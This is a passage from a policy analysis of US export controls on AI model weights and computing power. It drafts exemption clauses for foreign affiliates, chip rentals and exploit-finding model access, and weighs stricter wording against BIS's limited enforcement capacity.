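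2. A developer may keep weights at a facility that a group company owns or rents, to run the model for customers, repair it or store a backup, if:
   - the facility is outside Macau and the Country Group D:5 countries;
   - the group owns all of the company, and no person or company from those places owns a quarter of any firm in the ownership chain or can direct one;
   - the developer gives BIS the address 30 days ahead and reports every month on each copy and on everyone who could make another, including the staff of a hosting company;
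   - staff work on the weights only on systems that don't let them take a copy away.
3. A court or regulator in the developer's own country may examine the weights on the developer's premises. An order from another government does not permit a transfer, and the developer must tell BIS about it within two days.
4. Permission for each facility lasts one year. The developer must delete the copies there when the permission or the work ends, and before the group gives up any part of the company.
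5. The developer must be able to prove that it met these conditions. Its ultimate parent is liable if any group company breaks them.

**Payroll data.** A developer's subsidiary in Shanghai needs records to pay its 40 employees. Paragraph 1 allows the developer to send them, even to a Country Group D:5 country, because it doesn't allow weights to be sent with the records. But if the whole group shares one password system, an administrator in Shanghai who can reset passwords could use an engineer's account to reach the weights. The company would therefore have to run the Shanghai office's accounts separately, which would cost much less than splitting a worldwide customer database because few people need access to weights.

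**Debugging by a foreign subsidiary.** Engineers in Bangalore investigate a server that keeps crashing while it runs the model. Paragraph 2 allows the work if the developer registered the site in time. When the server crashes, its software may save everything in memory to a file, which can include the weights. An engineer would often send that file to the chip's manufacturer for help. Under the clause, the file has to stay on the protected system, and the developer needs a license to let the manufacturer's staff examine it. These requirements slow the repair, but without them a routine support request could disclose the weights.

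The hosting company's staff are also a risk. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2011 BIS opinion that cloud providers need no license for foreign IT staff who can reach controlled data on their networks. The clause requires the developer to identify these people in its reports, but doesn't require the hosting company to check them. A stricter version would require the developer to encrypt the weights so that the host's staff can't read them.

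If a Munich court hearing a patent case orders the developer's German subsidiary to give an expert a copy of the model, paragraph 3 doesn't allow the transfer. The developer must tell BIS and apply for a license, or persuade the court to let the expert work at the developer's US premises, which would also need a license if the expert could reach the weights. Meanwhile, the subsidiary may face fines in Germany. Drafters could avoid this by letting allied courts examine weights on site, but the clause would be longer and would need a list of approved countries.

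No wording can help if the police seize the servers. The developer's only protection is to avoid keeping copies where seizure is likely, and the clause requires this only for Macau and the D:5 countries.

If the group sells a fifth of its Brazilian subsidiary to a local investor, the developer must delete the weights there before the sale closes, because the group will no longer own the whole company. The EU's in-house exemption has a similar rule for technology when an outsider buys a subsidiary. An auditor could compare the monthly reports with the deletion records, though neither would show a secret copy.

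If a company in Shenzhen buys 30 percent of the developer itself, paragraph 2 no longer covers any copies abroad. But the developer needs no exemption for the weights in California, because it hasn't transferred them. CFIUS could review the purchase. Otherwise the control itself would have to treat a change of owner as a transfer, as the remote access rule does when a data center starts serving different customers.

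### A clause for computing power

The remote access rule's exception for recommender systems depends on the customer's purpose, which the data center often can't see. A tighter version would restrict the equipment instead:

1. A data center may rent chips above the 12,000,000 TPP threshold to Chinese and other covered companies, for choosing the products or posts that they show their own users.
2. It must reserve particular machines for this work. Fast links may join no more than 64 of the chips, and the groups may communicate only over ordinary networks.
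3. The total for all such customers, across linked data centers, may not exceed 120,000,000 TPP.
4. Before the service starts, the data center must tell BIS who owns and controls each customer. It must report every month on the machines in use.
5. The customer may not use the machines for other work or pass models trained on them to other companies. The permission lasts one year.

Training a large model usually requires many chips that constantly exchange results, while serving recommendations to users can be split among small groups of chips. A group of 64 chips, each rated at 20,000 TPP and running at 40 percent of top speed, would need more than three years to do the computing that went into DeepSeek's V3 model. The customer could still have spare capacity at night equal to ten times the threshold, but combining it would be much harder.

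An inspector can check the cables without reading anyone's software. The condition would burden companies whose recommenders now resemble language models, since they would have to train their largest recommenders at home or under a license. It would also weaken if developers got better at training across slow connections, so BIS would have to review the number 64 every year.

### A clause for restricted capabilities

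Some controls could apply to what a model does, even if nobody receives its weights. Suppose a developer needs a license to let foreign customers use a model that finds flaws in software and writes working attacks. Companies have an ordinary reason to want this, because they test their own networks for weaknesses. An exemption might read:

1. A developer may let a company use the capability, through the developer's own servers, on systems that the company owns or has written permission to test.
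2. The developer must first check who owns and controls the company and identify each person who will use the service. The company may not share access with an affiliate the developer hasn't checked.
3. The company may send a working attack only to the maker of the flawed software.
4. The developer must keep a record of requests and answers for two years and report any use against other systems within three days.
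5. The permission lasts six months. If BIS withdraws it without finding misuse, customers have 30 days to wind down.

The developer handles every request, so it has better evidence than a chip seller does. It can also test a customer's claim to own a system, for instance by asking the customer to place a code on it. The last condition is meant to avoid a repeat of mid-2026, when Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models with little notice.

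Paragraph 3 is the weakest part. An attack is a piece of text, and nothing stops a dishonest employee from copying it off the screen. Two years of recorded requests would also be dangerous to keep, because they would amount to a list of unrepaired flaws in many companies' networks. Some security firms would refuse to use the service for that reason. Keeping the records for less time would reduce the danger but give investigators less to examine.

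### The case against tightening

Each condition takes time to meet, and much of that work falls on organizations the rule isn't aimed at. The law firm Parker Poe (2026) told clients to prepare for the Affiliates Rule's return by tracing who owned their main business partners. Its advice covered universities that share technology with foreign researchers and retailers that buy goods from China. Few of these would have dealt with a listed company's subsidiary on purpose.

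Tighter exemptions also send more business to the licensing office, which is already slow. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported in April 2026 that reviews took months. BIS had lost nearly 20 percent of its staff to turnover and was processing about 25 percent fewer licenses, delaying billions of dollars in exports. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) cited a lack of policy direction as another cause. A company that can't wait may give up a harmless sale or look for a way around the rule. Applied Materials kept using its Korean route while its applications were unanswered.

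Over-compliance is harder to measure, because a company that turns away a lawful customer rarely announces it. Unclear rules make it more likely. Mondaq describes "industry-wide confusion" over BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies may also have fewer chances to ask questions. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) found that the Commerce Department was emphasizing enforcement and engaging less with industry. Strict checks can also encourage concealment. Standard Chartered removed Iranian names from lawful payments because American banks' filters delayed them.

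Allied governments resent rules that treat their companies as suspects. They and industry protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS abandoned it. Malaysia's data centers now need licenses that their American-owned competitors can avoid, so Malaysia has less reason to help American inspectors. BIS can't visit a foreign data center without some cooperation.

These objections are strongest against rules that cover thousands of ordinary exporters and weaker against the weights clause, which would apply to a few developers that already guard their models closely. Allies would still object if the clause kept their own companies from holding copies.

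### Wording or enforcement

A more basic objection is that enforcement matters more than wording. The *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that Justice Department cases revealed billions of dollars' worth of AI chips smuggled into China, often through shell companies. Better-drafted exemptions won't stop smugglers, who don't need them. The group wants more officers abroad and better computer systems.

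Evidence on enforcement capacity supports this view. BIS (2025) told Congress that its enforcement agents handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, far more than at comparable agencies. An agent working 220 days a year would have less than five days for each case or lead. A former senior BIS agent said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that most field offices had only 10 to 12 agents.

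Coverage abroad is thinner. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, BIS had export control officers in nine foreign locations. One officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, where the best-documented chip rentals took place. Heritage also said BIS relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008 that couldn't handle its current number of applications.

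BIS has grown, but so has its workload. GAO counted 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, and found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan. For fiscal year 2027, BIS asked for 1,077 positions, including 290 more agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. It also wanted to increase the number of its officers abroad from 25 to more than 65.

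The recent penalties that supporters of the request cite are poor evidence that BIS is detecting more violations now. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that BIS imposed over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal year 2026, a record pace. But roughly 98 percent of that total was a single penalty of about $252.5 million against Applied Materials, for shipments that ended in 2022.

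Enforcement also can't stop conduct that no rule forbids. More agents might have found Iscar Turkey's sales to Iran before an anonymous tip revealed them, or noticed the missing names in Standard Chartered's payments. But they could have done nothing about Halliburton's subsidiary, if it was as independent as the company claimed, or about suppliers selling to Huawei's unlisted affiliates, or about an ordinary cloud service renting chips to a Chinese customer. Those cases needed different rules. More agents also would not have stopped the sales to Huawei that officials themselves had licensed.

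Wording also affects how much work enforcement takes. An agent would need a customer's software, and probably its staff's messages, to prove that it trained a language model on chips it had rented for recommendations. Proving that the data center had linked 600 chips when the limit was 64 would take only an inspection or the purchase records for the network. With less than five days per case, the wording may determine whether anyone investigates.

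Reports help only if officials have time to read them. A few specialists could read monthly reports on weights from every leading developer and ask about any unexplained copies. If BIS required the same reports from every exporter with a Chinese customer, most would probably go unread, and a company with something to hide would soon realize this.
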